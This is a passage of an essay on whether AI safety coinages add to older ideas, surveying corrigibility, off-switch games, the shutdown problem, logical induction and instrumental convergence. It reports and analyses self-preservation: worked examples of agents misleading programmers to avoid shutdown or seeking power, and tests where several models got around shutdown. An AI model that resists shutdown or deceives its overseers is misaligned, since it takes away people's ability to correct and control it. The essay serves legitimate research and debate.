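The measure also depends on vocabulary because it uses keywords. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although Roytburg and Miller say that both deal with the opacity of AI models. The study may put two people who work on that problem in different groups because of the word they use, so it can't be used to show that different words keep people apart.

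Their other results suggest a milder split than the headline figure does. The table shows how many pairs of authors are linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| One safety, one ethics | 16.9% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |

Ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. The share was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide, because a few prolific authors connect everybody.

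The study leaves out forum posts, so it may miss the most isolated alignment authors. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, cited in *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing research. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of the harm done by a separate vocabulary. People can read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together, and two groups can collaborate closely and still repeat what a third group did in 1955.

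*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats the safety community as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It examines four things that sustain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Its account explains how newcomers learn what counts as a good question. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, or how much work its members duplicate.

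### Which came first, the name or the isolation?

A new name can keep people from older work, as it did for the reader who looked up "conservation of expected evidence". But that reader was already on Yudkowsky's blog, and it is harder to show that new names caused the separation in the first place.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes several causes of the field's insularity that are unrelated to vocabulary. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which seems too long to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Much of the field's funding comes from a small circle of donors, and many of its researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

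In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Only the second reason concerns language, and it is as much about the conventions of a research paper as about terms. Some safety researchers see the isolation as a fault of their own community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts, who included insularity among the mistakes they named.

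Using the same terms does not prevent researchers from overlooking related work. Perrier overlooked Altman's book even though researchers had kept using the book's name for the problem, and the two interpretability communities duplicated work even though both used the term "probes".

Ngo's account allows a third possibility, that new ideas produced both the new names and the isolation. That may be true of situational awareness. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wentworth's committees were nearly the same idea as the economists' incomplete preferences, yet he didn't find their work.

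People probably worked apart and named things as they went, and the names then made it harder for them and others to find earlier work. In that case, listing the older terms beside a new one would make searches easier, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to search. The new alignment journal is an attempt to provide that reason. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, its founders planned to pay reviewers, credit them by name and have them write abstracts that place each paper in context.

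*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that major conferences set up separate pools of reviewers for the different kinds of alignment research. These reviewers would know their own subfield better, but someone from another field is often more likely to recognise an old theorem under a new name.

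## When a new term adds something

A reviewer who can spot an old theorem under a new name also has to recognise when a new term isn't redundant. Four signs suggest that a coinage has content of its own:

- It separates cases that the old term lumps together, as "superposition" and "goal misgeneralization" do.
- It allows a theorem or experiment that nobody could state in the old vocabulary, such as the guarantee for quantilizers.
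- It corrects a wrong inference.
- Specialists outside the field adopt it.

### Corrigibility and the emergency stop

Engineers have long required machines to have a manual override. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015) requires an emergency stop to work at all times, respond to a single human action and override the machine's other functions. A stamping press that meets the standard stops when someone hits the red button, and it does nothing to prevent anyone from reaching the button.

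Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered machines that might. They call an agent *corrigible* if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken.
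4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An agent that maximises expected utility needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent and being switched off is worth c. If it does nothing, its programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By misleading them it can cut that to 0.1, but the effort lowers the value of the finished task to 9. The two options are worth

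do nothing: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

mislead: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

so the agent misleads them whenever c is below 7.75. A high c creates the opposite problem. If the agent can raise the probability of a press to 0.9 at the same cost, it will do so whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved both effects in general. They warned that an agent that wants to be switched off might do deliberate harm to make people press the button.

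With c = 10, neither kind of manipulation is worthwhile. But the agent then has no reason to repair a broken button if the repair takes any effort or resources, so it isn't fully corrigible. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

The worry predates the term "corrigibility". Alan Turing spoke in a 1951 radio talk of "turning off the power at strategic moments", and economists have described managers who entrench themselves by making themselves costly to replace. Those managers want to keep their jobs, whereas this agent resists shutdown only because it can't finish its task while it is off. The term "manual override" doesn't distinguish between two machines with identical, working off switches when only one has a reason to stop people from using its switch, but "corrigibility" does. *Human Control* (2023) divides the idea further and proves how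 a variant of corrigibility relates to two neighbouring properties.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) added an off switch to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot serves a person whose goals it doesn't fully know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

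In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her, U, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree with probability 0.6, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is still slightly better if Rob is confident that she will like the hotel. For example, if U is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

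Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, asking is never worse, and is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. They call their reasoning exactly analogous to an older theorem, that free information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good published a well-known proof of that theorem in 1967. Neth checked whether the theorem's known limits apply here. An agent may rationally refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, or if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly, which no physical machine can be.

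Rob must also hear the answer correctly. Suppose that in the second version Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability e. Asking is then worth 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e. This falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%, and above that error rate Rob should book the room without asking.

People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where a robot stops deferring. They assume that its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the person approves an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. The robot defers if and only if

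|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ = 10 and β = 5, the robot defers as long as the action's expected value is between −10 and 10. If it learns enough to halve its uncertainty, σ, the range shrinks to between −2.5 and 2.5. Deference that depends on uncertainty therefore decreases as the robot learns. Soares and colleagues similarly objected that an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

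Agrawal and colleagues also showed that robots that would each defer on their own may not defer together, unless the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In the paper's example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the AI knows which kind of code it wrote, and only the user knows which version is running.

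| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best by saying yes on the new version and no on the old one, which earns 1 on average. If the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI that shares the user's goals exactly may still do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

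### Shutdown without shared goals

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents whose preferences may differ from people's. According to the first, an agent that prefers outcomes in which nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't object to the act of tampering with the button.

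The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about when they shut down. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Each short-run outcome can therefore tie with at most one long-run outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. The third theorem implies that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept less progress on its goal now to influence the button later.

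The second and third theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, which is why Thornley wants agents with gaps in their preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of different run lengths when it chooses, so it has no reason to give up anything for a longer run.

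Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's first theorem doesn't include a request for the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told. Similarly, an AI might treat an urgent request as evidence of danger, or care about obeying it, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But the objection assumes that the AI cares about human preferences to some degree, and Thornley wanted a safeguard for cases where that can't be relied on.

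Thorstad also thinks Thornley's remedy gives up too much. An agent that could collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one would choose each length half the time and average 50.5 coins. This loss occurs only when the agent controls the length of its run, and an operator could still choose the longer one.

Thorstad discusses tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Much of it was probably confusion about conflicting instructions, which is less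 alarming than a drive to survive but still makes shutdown unreliable.

Newer work tries to construct corrigible agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, by having it pursue the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks obedience above the task instead of combining the two into one score. Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible. That result depends little on the new concept, since Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the same is true of almost any property of what a program computes.

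Outside specialists have taken up the problem more readily than the term "corrigibility". Neth and Thornley published in a philosophy journal, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) presented *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* at a conference on imprecise probability. Most of them write about shutdown or off switches, which are only part of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility.

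### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge (1962) also implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with probability theory. In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker theory in which a person may treat a statement as possible until they know it is false. This permits doubt about the digit but gives little guidance on how much doubt is reasonable.

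*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, sets a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. Each day, a reasoner publishes its probabilities as prices between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually settles more sentences. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling shares that a computer can carry out in polynomial time (roughly, quickly). The trader *exploits* the reasoner if, across all outcomes the prover hasn't yet ruled out, the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no trader exploits.

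Suppose that each day the reasoner sets a price of 0.05 on a new sentence of the form "this digit of π is a 7", always about a digit too remote to calculate that day. A trader buys one share, waits for the prover to settle it, and buys another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, then after 1,000 shares the trader has paid 50 and received about 100, and its profit keeps growing. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't stay at 0.05. They settle near 0.1 if the digits have no pattern that a fast trader can detect.

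The older Dutch book arguments required that no bookmaker could guarantee a profit, even one who already knew the digit being bet on. Garrabrant and colleagues required this only for bookmakers who compute quickly, whom they call traders. They proved that for any such theorem prover there is a computable logical inductor. Their method lists all the traders, gives each a limited budget, merges them into one and finds prices at which the merged trader can't profit. The method is far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, so the prices may be poor on any particular day.

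This term distinguishes two reasoners whom Hacking's theory treats alike: one who always prices the digits at 0.05 and one who learns to price them at 0.1. It also corrects the inference that only an omniscient reasoner can avoid exploitation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) acknowledges the older problem by using the philosophers' term in its title, and offers logical induction as a partial solution.

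The term does worst on adoption. One of the main extensions, a 2023 theory of decisions by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, came partly from the same circle of researchers. The old problem still matters, though. Neth doubts that an AI can be certain of updating correctly, partly because of proofs from the 1990s that exact updating is computationally intractable.

### Instrumental convergence

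Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person's power is their present means to some future good, and that people keep seeking more of it because they can't secure what they have without it. John Rawls (1971) used the term *primary goods* for things, such as liberties, opportunities and income, that rational people want whatever else they want. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about machines. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, some means, such as resources and self-preservation, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

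Rawls's idea is very close to Bostrom's, but he used it to ask what a just society should distribute, and his list includes self-respect, which a paperclip maximiser could do without. Hobbes's argument depends on rivals who might take what one has. Bostrom's thesis assumes neither human psychology nor rivals, which makes it a generalisation of the older ideas and not a finer distinction within them.

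It did correct a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that some people had argued an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The example with c shows why that doesn't follow.

In the 2021 published version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, first released in 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved part of the thesis as a theorem. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off, or go right to a junction that leads to three other end states. It stays in whichever end state it reaches, and cares so much about the long run that only the reward there matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18.

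*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains the general result that if the part of the environment on the right contains a copy of the part on the left, more reward functions favour going right. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally. The results about final destinations also assume that the agent hardly discounts the future. Hobbes and Rawls had no way to state this theorem. Economists had a related idea in *turnpike theory*, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, and Turner and colleagues cite it.

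But the theorem counts reward functions, and training doesn't pick one at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites extensions that cover some imperfect agents and agents with learned goals. The extension to learned goals, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the training situations. Most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown when an agent in a new situation can either shut down or move to one of many states that it can keep revisiting.

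Thorstad argues that real systems don't learn like this. A person who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new, and a model that has learned about theft probably won't either. He is right that the assumption is implausible, but the CoinRun agent also carried a pattern over from training, and it was the wrong one. Without the assumption, the theorem no longer predicts that trained systems will avoid shutdown, though nothing yet guarantees that they will accept it.

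In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a thesis strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. It proves that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but also that not every pair of options can be ranked by how much power they give. For example, money may serve some goals better and computing power others, so neither gives more power overall. The thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal.

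### Where the signs disagree

A theorem alone is weak evidence that a new term adds something, because some theorem can be proved from any precise definition. The evidence is stronger when the theorem concerns what people use the term for. The theorem about logical inductors does this by showing that reasoners who meet the definition exist. Turner's theorem is weaker evidence for "instrumental convergence", because it concerns how many reward functions favour an action, and people mostly cite that term to predict what trained systems will do.

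Philosophers have discussed instrumental convergence, often critically, far more than logical induction. Their attention shows that the claim matters if true, but it doesn't show that the concept is new.

Instrumental convergence also shows that a term can correct a mistake without adding much to an old idea. In 1971, anyone who applied Rawls's reasoning to a machine could have predicted that the machine might resist being switched off. The new term was useful because hardly anyone had applied the reasoning that way.

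When the signs conflict, the best guide to whether a concept is new is whether it distinguishes cases that existing terms don't. One clear example is enough, such as two machines that have the same working off switch but leave it alone for different reasons. A critic can check that example without waiting to see who adopts the word.
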